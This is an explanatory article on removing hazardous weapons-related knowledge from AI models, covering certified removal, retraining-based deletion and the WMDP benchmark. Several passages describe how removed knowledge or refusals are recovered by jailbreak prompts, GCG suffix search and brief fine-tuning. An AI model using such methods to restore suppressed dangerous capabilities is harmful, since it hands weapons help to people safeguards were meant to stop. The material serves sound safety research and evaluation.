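# Provable guarantees and empirical checks for removing hazardous knowledge from AI models

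## What it means to remove hazardous knowledge from a model

Removing hazardous knowledge from an AI model means changing the model, or how its developer trains it, so that it no longer holds information that would materially help someone cause mass harm. The usual concerns are biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The field that studies removal, called machine unlearning, began with privacy. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, the "right to be forgotten", lets people ask a company to delete their personal data, and researchers had to work out what such a request means for a model already trained on that data. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes how the field's aims then spread to copyrighted text, toxic content and dangerous capabilities, which are a model's abilities to help with harmful tasks, whichever training data they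 came from.

In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats voluntarily, and Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that no law required it to. Blocking also works only while the company runs the model. A model without the knowledge would be safer no matter who ran it, so developers and regulators would like to know whether removal is possible and how to check that it worked.

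Hazardous knowledge is hard to remove from a language model because a developer cannot look up a fact and erase it. The model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts a little with every batch of text. No block of weights corresponds to a document the way a row in a database does.

### Three targets of removal

A developer who promises to remove hazardous knowledge could mean removing the influence of listed training records, the information that the model can state or infer, or the model's ability to help with a harmful task. Removing one of these can easily leave the others in place.

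Suppose a model's training data include three documents that give the temperature at which a certain toxin breaks down: a journal article, a review that cites it, and a forum post that repeats the number in different words. The developer searches the data and finds the article and the review, but misses the forum post. The developer then retrains the model from scratch on everything except the two documents found. This removes the influence of those two documents exactly, without approximation. But the new model still gives the right temperature because it learned the number from the forum post, and it can help someone handle the toxin about as well as the old model could.

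Deleting the forum post as well might not be enough. The model may infer the number from what it learned about similar toxins. If it can't, a user can paste the number into the prompt, and a model that retains general chemistry knowledge can explain how to use it.

Liu makes the same point with the sentence "Biden is the US president", which appears in news articles, books and text messages, so even exact unlearning of some listed examples would not be enough to remove it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) discuss a real case, the image generator CommonCanvas, which was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences. Its training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it does contain people's own photographs from places like Disney World, and those were enough for the model to draw something that looks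 a lot like Mickey Mouse.

It is hard to decide where to stop deleting knowledge about weapons. Bogen and colleagues note that a high school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and hardly anyone wants a model that knows no high school chemistry. They also argue that the ability to make such a molecule depends partly on the user. Someone who already has a recipe may need only one innocuous detail, or an explanation of a step they don't understand.

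### Removing information and suppressing output

Much of the confusion in this field comes from using one word for two activities, which Bogen and colleagues distinguish as removal and suppression. In removal, the developer takes records out of the training data and trains a model without them, or uses a shortcut proven to produce a nearly equivalent model. In suppression, the developer restricts the model's outputs, either by training the finished model further until it stops giving certain answers or by putting a filter between the unchanged model and the user. Either way, the suppressed information may still be in the weights.

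By this division, heuristic unlearning is a form of suppression, despite its name. It edits a trained model to perform badly on a subject, with no theorem about what knowledge remains. Some of these edits may well destroy information, but a model's failure to answer a direct question doesn't show whether the fact is gone or still stored in the model.

Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, tested this with harmless geography facts. They trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse questions such as "What is the capital of Canada?" Both copies refused all 159 test questions. The experimenters then had a smaller model propose candidate answers and asked the refusing models about each candidate, yes or no. When the true answer was among the candidates, the refusing models picked it 90.8% of the time, against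 96.2% for the unmodified model. This is a little less damning than it looks, since across all 159 facts the procedure did no better than the small model's own most frequent answer. A stronger result came from models that Proud and Fram had edited with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal representations of a subject. The deepest edits cut accuracy to between 47% and 60% when the test ranked possible completions of a sentence. When the test asked for yes or no, the same models identified the true answer for every fact. (Those edits also did more damage to neighbouring skills than Proud and Fram's limits allowed, so they would have failed as a product anyway.)

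Researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

### The retrained reference

The forget set contains the training records whose influence the developer wants to remove, and the retain set contains the rest of the training data. To say that the forget set has left no influence on a model, one needs to compare that model with one trained without those records. The standard comparison is the retrained reference, a model that the developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone.

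Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, formalize this as follows. Let A be the training procedure, D the full data and S the forget set. The original model is A(D), and the reference is A(D∖S), the model retrained without S. To avoid the time and expense of retraining, an unlearning procedure starts from A(D) and tries to produce a model close to A(D∖S) in much less time and for much less money. Training a modern model can take up to several weeks and cost up to millions of dollars, according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022). In the competition that Triantafillou and colleagues ran in 2023, entries had to finish in roughly a fifth of the retraining time.

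Training starts from random weights and uses the data in random order, so two runs of the same recipe give different models. The comparison is therefore between two probability distributions over models. If the distributions are identical, the procedure achieves exact deletion.

The retrained reference has weaknesses as a standard, and they are serious for hazardous knowledge. The reference can still learn hazardous facts from the retain set. In the toxin example it gives the temperature, so an edited model that also gives it passes. The reference is also not unique. *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) points out that a developer could validly unlearn by retraining on the same retain set with different settings, and a sensitive statistical test would still detect a difference. For the subjects people most want to remove, the reference may not exist. Liu observes that nobody is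 likely to have a language model trained without Wikipedia articles.

### Indistinguishability as a guessing game

The usual measure of whether an unlearned model is close enough to the reference comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's data can affect a published result. It is easiest to understand as a game. A referee tosses a coin. On heads, the referee trains a model on all the data, applies the unlearning update and gives the result to a player. On tails, the player gets a model trained without the forget set. The player may query the model, read its weights or train it further, with unlimited computing power, and must then say whether the model was updated or retrained.

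Two random outcomes are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if their probabilities for any event differ by at most a factor e^ε plus δ. Taking the player's verdict as the event gives

Pr[says "updated" | updated model] ≤ e^ε × Pr[says "updated" | retrained model] + δ

and the definition requires the same inequality with the two models swapped. The left side is the player's detection rate. The probability on the right is the false-alarm rate. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, the factor is about 2.72, so a player who raises false alarms on 5% of retrained models can detect at most 2.72 × 5%, or about 14%, of updated ones.

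Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013) proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* that the (ε, δ) condition holds if and only if limits of this kind hold for every possible decision rule. Triantafillou and colleagues adapted the result to unlearning. Certified removal is an update that provably meets the condition.

A guarantee can be weak even when ε looks small. At ε = 1, the best possible player still guesses right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the example, the detection rate could not exceed 5.5% at ε = 0.1, but it could reach 95% at ε = 3, where the theorem still holds but guarantees almost nothing.

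### Who is attacking

The player in that game wants to know whether certain records were used in training, but someone building a weapon only wants help. What that person can do depends mostly on their access to the model.

One kind of attacker can only send prompts. The model runs on the developer's computers, and the attacker sees its answers and perhaps their probabilities. This attacker mainly uses jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass the model's restrictions. The developer can monitor and filter the traffic and close accounts.

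Another attacker has the model's weights, because the developer released them or someone stole them. This attacker can fine-tune the model (train it a bit further on chosen examples) or alter the weights directly, without anyone watching. Commercial services that let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it fall in between.

Access to a model's weights usually makes it much easier for an attacker to recover removed knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, says that jailbreak prompts are enough for casual extraction of hazardous knowledge, while determined extraction from an unlearned model requires full access. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) found the same general pattern, with notable exceptions where prompts alone recovered more than an attack that used the model's internals. A model that resists an attack on its internals may therefore still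 reveal hazardous knowledge when prompted.

No edit can stop an attacker who has the model's weights from ever recovering the removed knowledge because, as Proud and Fram point out, anyone with enough computing power can train a new model from scratch. A developer can make recovery more expensive, but the price can still be very low. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied biological models trained on data without viral proteins. They restored the missing performance for about $80 of computing time, even in the largest model they tried.

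### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers can't publish a test on how to build a bioweapon, so they use a stand-in. The most common is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) and which cost more than $200,000 to build. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, down from 4,157 in a draft. Each question has four answer choices, so blind guessing scores 25%.

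The benchmark's questions cover precursors to the dangerous knowledge, components of it, and closely related topics. The hope is that a model that has lost this knowledge has lost the dangerous knowledge too. Li and colleagues had some evidence for this. While writing the benchmark, they set aside 122 biosecurity questions as too sensitive to release, and the models they tested scored about the same on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning.

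Their own unlearning method, called CUT in the draft, lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on the biosecurity questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. CUT also removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology, which a student or a doctor might reasonably want.

According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that the model probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, but a high score does not show that it is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. Bogen and colleagues are more concerned about low scores. They object that multiple-choice questions never test what happens when a user supplies the missing facts in the prompt and asks the model to reason about them. Li and colleagues also assumed that the attacker works through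 the developer's interface, so a score of 25% is weak evidence about what someone with the model's weights could do.

### What a theorem covers and what a test covers

A theorem about indistinguishability covers every attack that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody has invented yet, while a test covers only the attacks that testers ran.

Proud and Fram count removal as successful only if the model's best performance on the removed subject, over all attacks within some budget and all ways of asking, stays below a threshold. An experiment can try only a few of the enormous number of possible attacks and phrasings, so the highest score it finds is only a lower limit on the true maximum. No number of failed attacks can prove that removal succeeded, though one successful attack is enough to disprove it. Tests also give only lower limits on ε. If a test detects 40% of updated models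 with 5% false alarms, then, sampling error aside, ε is at least the natural logarithm of 40/5, about 2.1. If the test detects nothing, ε may still be large, and Triantafillou and colleagues say that a poor attacker's failure is little evidence of the quality of unlearning.

In the WMDP work, Li and colleagues attacked their edited 34-billion-parameter model with GCG, an automated search for strings of text that force an answer. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps, while the edited model still produced gibberish after 2,500. That was encouraging, but the test covered only one kind of attack on one question from each of two subjects. Proud and Fram cite later work in which fine-tuning on unrelated text restored benchmark accuracy after RMU, the method in the published version of the benchmark. They also saw something similar with refusals. Training a model against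 one specific edit to its weights kept its refusal rate at 89% or higher under that kind of edit, but eight steps of fine-tuning removed the refusals.

A provable guarantee rests on mathematical assumptions, and Bogen and colleagues warn that real implementations don't always match them. When they don't, the guarantee no longer holds, even if the method seems to work. A guarantee that does hold only compares the model with the retrained reference. The player in the game may train the model further, so an attempt to restore an ability succeeds on a certified model with probability at most e^ε times its probability on the reference, plus δ. In the toxin example, the probability on the reference is already close to 100%, because the reference was trained on the forum post.

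## Certified removal of listed training records

Certified removal is useful only when it takes much less computation than retraining from scratch. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) introduced the definition that most later work builds on, and gave a method that satisfies it for linear models.

As before, A is the training procedure and D the full training data. Let x be the record to remove and M the removal update. M performs ε-certified removal if, for every set T of possible models,

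e^(−ε) ≤ P(M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T) / P(A(D∖x) ∈ T) ≤ e^ε

The inequality must hold for every dataset D and every record x in it. A looser version adds δ, which gives the (ε, δ)-indistinguishability of the guessing game. Because the condition covers every record, a developer doesn't need to know at training time which documents will turn out to be dangerous.

A model can be very close to the retrained model and still fail the definition. Guo and colleagues show this with a linear model in which each training record affects exactly one weight. Weight 7 is non-zero if record 7 was in the training data and exactly zero if it wasn't. An update that shrinks weight 7 to 0.0001 brings the model extremely close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at that weight can tell that record 7 was there. A certified method therefore has to move the model close to the retrained one and use randomness to hide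 the remaining gap.

### One Newton step on a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature of its input by a weight and adds up the results. In the method of Guo and colleagues, training looks for the weights w that minimise

L(w) = Σ ℓ(w·xᵢ, yᵢ) + (λn/2)‖w‖² + b·w

Here ℓ measures the error on one record, n is the number of records, and the middle term penalises large weights. The last term is unusual because it contains a random vector b, which the developer draws before training and keeps secret. This term tilts the loss a little, so training produces slightly different weights than it otherwise would.

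The loss has to be convex, or bowl-shaped, so that it has a single lowest point w*. The slope of the loss (its gradient) is zero there. When the developer deletes a record, its contribution to the slope disappears, and the old weights are no longer at the bottom of the bowl. Call the missing contribution Δ. Newton's method estimates the distance to the new bottom by dividing the slope by the curvature:

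w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

H is the Hessian, a matrix that holds the curvature of the loss on the remaining records. If that loss is exactly quadratic, this one step reaches the new minimum. Least-squares regression has a quadratic loss, so it gets exact deletion without noise. In logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification, the curvature changes along the way, so the step misses the minimum slightly.

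If the update misses the exact minimum, the gradient at the new weights isn't quite zero. Guo and colleagues call this gradient the gradient residual and prove that its length is at most 4γC²/(λ²(n−1)), where C bounds the size of the gradient from any one record and γ bounds how fast the curvature can change. For logistic regression with inputs of length at most 1, C is 1 and γ is 1/4, so the bound is 1/(λ²(n−1)). With a million records and λ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.01.

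The vector b hides this residual. A player in the guessing game who has the model's weights and all the retained records can compute the slope of the ordinary loss, without the b term, at those weights. The slope is −b for a retrained model and u − b for an updated model, where u is the residual. The player sees a single vector and doesn't know b, so if b comes from a wide enough distribution, both explanations are almost equally likely. A normal distribution with standard deviation cε′/ε in each coordinate is wide enough, where ε′ is the limit on the residual and δ = 1.5e^(−c²/2). For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, c is about 4.4, so the example needs a standard deviation of about 0.044.

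Residuals add up over successive deletions, so a hundred deletions need a hundred times as much noise as one, about 4.4 in the example. The developer has to choose the noise before training, and that choice sets a deletion budget. Once the accumulated limits on the residuals exceed the budget, the developer must retrain from scratch. Removing m records in one batch is faster but uses up the budget sooner, because the worst-case limit grows with m² instead of m. In practice, a limit computed from the actual data is several orders of magnitude smaller than the worst-case limit and allows correspondingly more deletions.

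Guo and colleagues tested the method on a million images from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, a model that could support more than 10,000 deletions scored 83.3%, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary model. Removal took 0.48 seconds, while retraining took 124 seconds. They also found that some records are harder to remove than others. In a test with handwritten digits, oddly shaped 3s and 8s influenced the weights most, and typical ones least. A rare technical document about a toxin may well be hard to remove for the same reason as the oddly shaped digits.

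The guarantee in the LSUN experiment covers only a linear model that sorted image features into categories. The features came from a large neural network that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram images. Guo and colleagues treated that network's training data as public and in no need of deletion, which is reasonable for privacy. In a language model, though, almost all the knowledge about toxins would be in the part that corresponds to this network, and their proof doesn't extend to that part because its loss isn't convex.

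### How many records, and how many steps

In *Remember What You Want to Forget* (2021), Sekhari and colleagues defined deletion capacity as the largest number of records a method can remove while keeping its certificate valid and the model's expected error on new data within a fixed tolerance. For convex losses, they showed that a Newton step plus noise has a capacity of the order of n/d^(1/4), where n is the number of training records and d is the number of weights. Differential privacy alone guarantees only about n/d^(1/2). Ignoring constants, a model with 10,000 weights and a million training records could lose 100,000 records by the first formula and 10,000 by the second.

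These results work best when a model has far more training records than weights. In *Certified Machine Unlearning Under High Dimensional Regime*, Zou, Auddy and colleagues (2025) studied linear models in which the numbers of records and weights grow in proportion. They concluded that one Newton step is unreliable in this setting, even for deleting a single record.

Let r be the distance between the updated weights and the retrained ones, and p the number of weights. Noise large enough to hide a gap of r changes a typical prediction by about √p × r/ε, so its effect becomes negligible only if r shrinks faster than 1/√p as the model grows. After one Newton step, r shrinks at roughly 1/√n, which isn't quite fast enough when n and p grow together. After two steps, it shrinks at roughly 1/n, which is fast enough. Zou and colleagues proved these rates only as upper bounds on the error. Their evidence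 that one step can't do better comes from simulations, which closely match the predicted rates.

Two steps of Newton's method are enough for any fixed number of deletions once the dataset is large enough. If the number of deletions m grows with the number of records n, the number of steps has to exceed 1 + log₂((1+α)/(1−3α)), where α = log(m+1)/log n. For a million records, the formula gives two steps for one deletion, three for nine and five for fifty. It breaks down at 99 deletions because the original model is too far from the retrained one for Newton's method to converge quickly. These numbers are only a guide, since the theorem describes a limit, but a forget set about a weapons subject could easily contain thousands of documents.

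The savings are also smaller than on LSUN. Zou and colleagues needed 4 to 20 Newton steps to retrain their models completely, so they estimate that stopping after one or two saves 50% to 90%. They also point out that Guo and colleagues' pseudo-code appears to omit the penalty term from H. A developer who copied it as printed would compute the wrong curvature, and the proof would not cover the resulting model.

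### Neural networks

A neural network's loss has many local minima, so retraining without a few records may lead to a different minimum from the original model's. The curvature can also be zero or negative, and dividing by it then gives a huge or meaningless step.

In *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024) keep the Newton step but add a constant λ to the curvature so that dividing by it stays stable. During training, they keep the weights inside a ball of radius C. They estimate the inverse curvature matrix, H⁻¹, from samples because the full matrix would be far too large, then add random noise to every weight. Their proof doesn't require convexity, but it does require limits on how fast the gradient and the curvature can change.

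Zhang and colleagues also use a slightly different definition. They compare the updated model with a retrained model that has had the same noise added, while Guo and colleagues compare it with the direct output of training. Adding noise to both models is fair for judging privacy, but the certificate doesn't show whether the updated model still works, because it holds perfectly even when there is enough noise to turn both models into random numbers.

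The largest network in the experiments was ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. After 1,000 training images of house numbers were removed, its score on new images fell from 93.26 to 92.94, and the update was more than ten times faster than retraining. However, the certificates guarantee little, because they have ε between 100 and 5,000 and δ between 0.1 and 1. At ε = 100 the factor e^ε has 44 digits, so the player in the guessing game could detect every updated model with practically no false alarms, and at δ = 1 any two models satisfy the definition.

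Zhang and colleagues also set the limits on gradient and curvature change to 1 by hand, because measuring them is intractable. They acknowledge that this makes the calculated ε and δ imprecise. Even with these convenient values, the proof guarantees very little. On a smaller network, the updated weights were about 26 away from the retrained ones, and the best proven limit on that distance was about 44. Since all the weights had to lie in a ball of radius 20, the original model could be at most 40 away from the retrained one, so leaving it unchanged would have given a tighter limit than the proven one.

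The scores on the deleted images fit this reading. On that smaller network, the original model scored 87.97 on the images to be removed and the certified model scored 87.83, while retraining lowered the score to 82.67. Zhang and colleagues also later corrected a mistake in the proof, which they traced to a misread formula in an earlier work. The correction multiplies one term of the limit by λ plus the gradient constant, which is about 2,000 at the ResNet-18 settings. They say their conclusions still hold, but anyone who calculated the noise from the first version would have added too little.

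Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, obtained a much stronger certificate by dropping the Newton step. They start from the original model, shrink its weight vector to a length of at most C₀, and continue training it only on the retained data. At every step they cap the gradient's length at C₁ and add noise to the weights.

The proof imagines two copies of this process, one starting from the original model and one from a model that never saw the forget set. The copies start at most 2C₀ apart. Because of the cap, each step can push them apart by at most 2γC₁, where γ is now the learning rate. Meanwhile the noise makes it harder and harder to tell which copy is which. In the simplest version, after T steps the process is certified if the noise variance per step is

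σ² = (9 ln(1/δ) / (ε²T)) × (C₀ + C₁γT)²

The argument holds whatever the shape of the loss and however the developer trained the original model, but it assumes that the developer follows the noisy procedure exactly.

The main experiments all used ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, which is a meaningful guarantee. The networks were tiny, with about 4,000 weights for handwritten digits and 20,000 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs. The forget set was a random tenth of the data. On CIFAR-10, the noisy steps cut accuracy almost to zero, and ordinary training on the retained data then repaired the model. It reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes through the data and 50% after 23, while retraining from scratch took 18 and 30 passes. The two approaches converge with more computing time, so the main burden of certification is the repair training. A stricter ε of 0.1 made the results significantly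 worse.

In one of the CIFAR-10 runs, the procedure halves the existing weights at each of 30 noisy steps, which reduces the direct contribution of the original weights to less than a billionth of its initial size. Any other influence of the original weights must come through the gradients computed during those steps.

Koloskova and colleagues also used a ResNet-18 trained on public images, but they froze it and removed the forget set only from a small three-layer network on top. The certificate still covers the whole model, because the frozen part is public and doesn't change. This method reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 about 10% faster than retraining the top layers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, it took 32 passes to reach 60%, compared with 34 for retraining. As in the LSUN experiment, the method doesn't remove anything the frozen part has learned.

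These methods all need the retained training data, which someone who downloads an open model usually doesn't have. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with similar data and adds extra noise to account for the difference. The theorem requires a strongly convex loss and the exact statistical distance between the two datasets. Without the original data, users can only estimate that distance, and Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may then be weaker. The method also requires access to the records being removed, so a regulator couldn't use it to remove documents that nobody has identified.

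### The noise a large model would need

Methods that add noise once, at the end, share a simple formula. If the updated weights are provably within a distance Δ of the retrained ones (Δ is a distance from here on), the noise on each weight needs a standard deviation of

σ ≥ (Δ/ε) × √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

If Δ = 0.01, ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the square root is about 4.84 and σ is about 0.097. Every weight gets independent noise, so the length of the whole noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. For a billion weights, the developer adds a noise vector of length about 0.097 × 31,600, or 3,060, to hide a gap of length 0.01.

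The noise is so large because the developer doesn't know the direction of the gap and has to add noise in every direction. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02, which is plausible for a language model, the entire weight vector has a length of about 630, and the noise is nearly five times as long.

For a usable certificate with noise at 1% of a typical weight, the developer would have to prove that the updated model is within about 0.00002 of the retrained one. Zhang and colleagues measured a distance of 26 on a small image classifier. At that distance, with the same ε and δ, the noise added to each weight would have a standard deviation σ of about 254.

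Networks tolerate changes in some directions much better than in others, so the length of the noise vector is an imperfect measure of damage. A developer can also spread the noise over many steps and repair the model afterwards, as Koloskova and colleagues do. But they name the number of weights as a main limitation of their method, and their savings over retraining were at most 50% on networks with 20,000 weights. A large language model has millions of times as many. If the noise wipes out most of what the model learned, repairing it takes a large part of the computation used in the original training run, and the developer might as well retrain from scratch, which gives exact deletion.

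### Altered copies of the removed records

Even with a sound certificate, an unlearned model may still recognise slightly altered copies of the removed records. In *The Unseen Threat*, Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026) changed images from the forget set too slightly for a person to notice, and checked whether the unlearned model still recognised them when a retrained model did not. They call this residual knowledge and measure it by dividing how often the unlearned model correctly labels altered copies of an image by how often the retrained model does. On CIFAR-10, more than 7% of the forget set showed residual knowledge under small changes.

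Hsu and colleagues argue that this can happen even when the unlearned model is certified. This seems to contradict the certificate, which is supposed to cover every possible test, including tests with altered images. When the player searches for a revealing alteration, they are only processing the model, and processing can't make two indistinguishable outcomes easier to tell apart.

This happens because a certificate compares two probability distributions over models, while the experiment compares one unlearned model with one retrained model. Suppose half of all retrained models recognise a certain altered photograph, depending on their random starting weights. If the removal is perfect, with ε and δ both zero, half of all unlearned models recognise it too. If the developer draws one model of each kind independently, then in a quarter of all pairs the unlearned model recognises the photograph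 and the retrained one doesn't. Two independently retrained models would disagree as often as an unlearned model and a retrained one.

Hsu and colleagues prove that when δ is nonzero, the odds for particular models can exceed the usual limit with a probability related to 2δ/(1−e^(−ε)), which is about 3 in 100,000 at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They also prove that in high dimensions it is practically inevitable that two models disagree somewhere near an image, but the theorem assumes that the models agree on no more than half of all possible inputs.

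A ratio above 1 for one pair of models doesn't show that information about the forget set has survived. Showing that would require knowing how much the ratio varies between independently retrained models. *The Unseen Threat* doesn't include this comparison in its main plots because they set the retrained model's ratio to 1 by definition. A ratio that stays high across many runs would be much better evidence. It would also count against the certificate, because the player could use it to win the guessing game more often than the theorem allows.

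When Hsu and colleagues trained the original model further on the retained images, its residual knowledge stayed about as high as before. Adding noise to this training reduced the residual knowledge but also lowered accuracy on new images from 94.3% to 90.7%.

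## Exact deletion by retraining one part: SISA and separable modules

Certified removal needs noise because the updated model never quite matches the retrained one. A developer can avoid the mismatch by confining each training record to one part of the model, then retraining only that part when the record must be deleted. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known way to do this, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training. It works with almost any kind of model, including deep neural networks.

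### How SISA works

Suppose a developer randomly divides a million training records into 20 shards of 50,000, with each record in exactly one shard, and divides each shard into 50 slices of 1,000. Bourtoule and colleagues used these numbers of shards and slices in their main experiments. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, and the models never exchange weights or gradients. Each model starts training on one slice, after which the developer saves a copy of its weights, called a checkpoint. The developer then adds another slice, continues training on all the slices added so far, and saves another checkpoint, repeating this until all 50 slices are in use. All 20 models answer each query, and the most common answer is the output.

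To delete a record from slice 30 of shard 4, the developer loads the checkpoint that this shard's model had after slice 29 and repeats the training from there without the record. The other 19 models never saw it, so they stay as they are. This is exact deletion, with a retrained ensemble of 20 models as the reference. (A single model trained on everything would usually be more accurate.)

Sharding cuts the retraining for one deletion by a factor of 20. Slicing saves at most a third of what remains, on average, because the last stages of training use nearly all of the shard's records and take the longest.

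Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA on batches of deletions that made up 0.003% of each dataset. SISA was 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch for 8 shopping records and 2.45 times faster for 18 images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. For 39 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, SISA was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points even though the model could make five guesses per image.

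ImageNet has about 1,300 photographs per category, so each of the 20 models learned a category from about 64 of them. Starting from a model already trained on public images greatly reduces the loss in accuracy. In a test with ten shards and a hundred categories, the loss was about 4 points, or less than 1 when the model was allowed five guesses. But as with certified removal, the deletion then doesn't cover anything in the public model.

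The speed-ups shrink on the larger datasets because those datasets had more deletions. Eight random deletions affect about 34% of 20 shards, 18 affect 60%, and 39 affect 86%.

### Scattered documents

If a developer deletes K records at random from S shards, each shard has a probability of (1 − 1/S)^K of losing none. For 100 hazardous documents and 20 shards, that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, only about 0.12 of the 20 shards are untouched, so the developer usually has to retrain all 20 models.

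The checkpoints don't help much either. A typical shard contains five of the documents, and the earliest is on average a sixth of the way through the slices. Restarting there saves only about 5% of the work, because the early stages use the least data. *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* (2025) measured SISA when every shard needed an update and found that it took about as long as full retraining.

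With 1,000 shards, the same 100 documents would affect only about 95 of them. But each model would then train on a thousandth of the data, and Bourtoule and colleagues saw accuracy drop by more than 5 points beyond 20 shards, even on simple tasks. SISA is well suited to the privacy requests they designed it for, which they expected to affect around one record in a million.

Checkpoints have the same weakness in a single language model. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logged the data order, random seeds and learning rates while training existing language models further, the largest with 2.8 billion weights. To delete records, the system returns to the last checkpoint before the first of them and replays the rest of the run with those records blanked out. The resulting weights matched a separate reference run bit for bit. But if m deleted records are scattered at random, the replay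 covers on average m/(m+1) of the run, even with a checkpoint immediately before the first one. That is half the run for one record, 95% for 20 and 99% for 100. Deleting a random 5% of the records from the largest model took 3,136 seconds, while the original run took 3,183. The log also covers only this further training, so anything the model learned earlier remains.

### Sharding by subject

Bourtoule and colleagues also considered a developer who can predict which records people will want deleted. They simulated users in three countries with different rates of deletion requests and put the records most likely to be deleted into fewer, smaller shards. This reduced the expected retraining, but accuracy fell from 95.7% to 94.4%.

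A developer could do the same with a dangerous subject by putting every document about toxins into one shard. All 100 deletions would then affect only one model, which the developer could discard. But the developer would have to label the hazardous documents before training. If the developer missed ten of the 100 and those ten landed at random in the other 19 shards, deleting them later would mean retraining about eight more models. Gradient routing, which trains one network so that labelled data mainly changes a removable part, also depends on labels.

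A developer who has good labels could instead leave the hazardous documents out of training. A separate shard is worth the trouble only if some users, such as a vaccine laboratory, should still have the knowledge. Majority voting would serve those users poorly, because the 19 models trained without the toxin documents would outvote the one trained on them.

### From voting to adapters

Voting works best when there are few possible answers. A language model chooses each word from tens of thousands of candidates, so 20 models could produce 20 different but equally good ones. Averaging their probabilities avoids this problem, but the developer still has to run every model for every word, and each was trained on only a twentieth of the text. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) notes that adding shards reduces the resources needed for deletion but increases those needed for training and use, and makes the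 ensemble perform worse.

*Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, calls SISA-style methods "rarely practical for modern LLMs", partly because of the storage they need. But storage looks like the smaller problem, since a thousand checkpoints of a model with 7 billion weights take up about 14 terabytes at two bytes per weight. Storing them would cost a few hundred dollars a month at the cloud prices that Bourtoule and colleagues quote.

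More practical designs keep one shared model frozen and use the removable data only to train adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) applies sharding and slicing to adapters for models like Llama. Deletion is exact for the data used to train the adapters, but the method explicitly assumes that nobody asks to delete anything from the original training data, where most of the hazardous knowledge would be.

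*Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale* (2025) merges up to 2,500 separately fine-tuned models into one, and deletes a dataset by redoing the merge without the model trained on it. Earlier merging methods gained accuracy by sharing information across the datasets, which could make exact deletion require too much computation. In the new method, the weights kept from each model depend only on a random vector and that model's own data. Each deletion needs up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods.

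### FlexOlmo's removable experts

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) makes the removable parts much larger. It is a mixture of experts, a network in which each layer has several parallel blocks (the experts) and a router that picks which of them process each word. It starts from a public model of 7 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text. Each data owner copies the public expert and trains the copy on their own data alongside the original, which stays frozen along with all the shared layers. Training changes only the copy and its row in the router, a list of numbers that determines how highly the router scores that expert for each word.

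The developer combines the experts by putting them side by side and stacking their router rows, and deletes an owner's data by removing that owner's expert and row. Shi and colleagues state that this guarantees complete removal. They are right about the basic version, where the deletion is exact and needs no retraining because nothing else in the model ever depended on the data.

The full model combines the public expert with seven others, trained on news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone and 47.6 for the best method that averages the outputs of separate models. Removing the news expert lowered the news-writing score and left the other scores largely unchanged.

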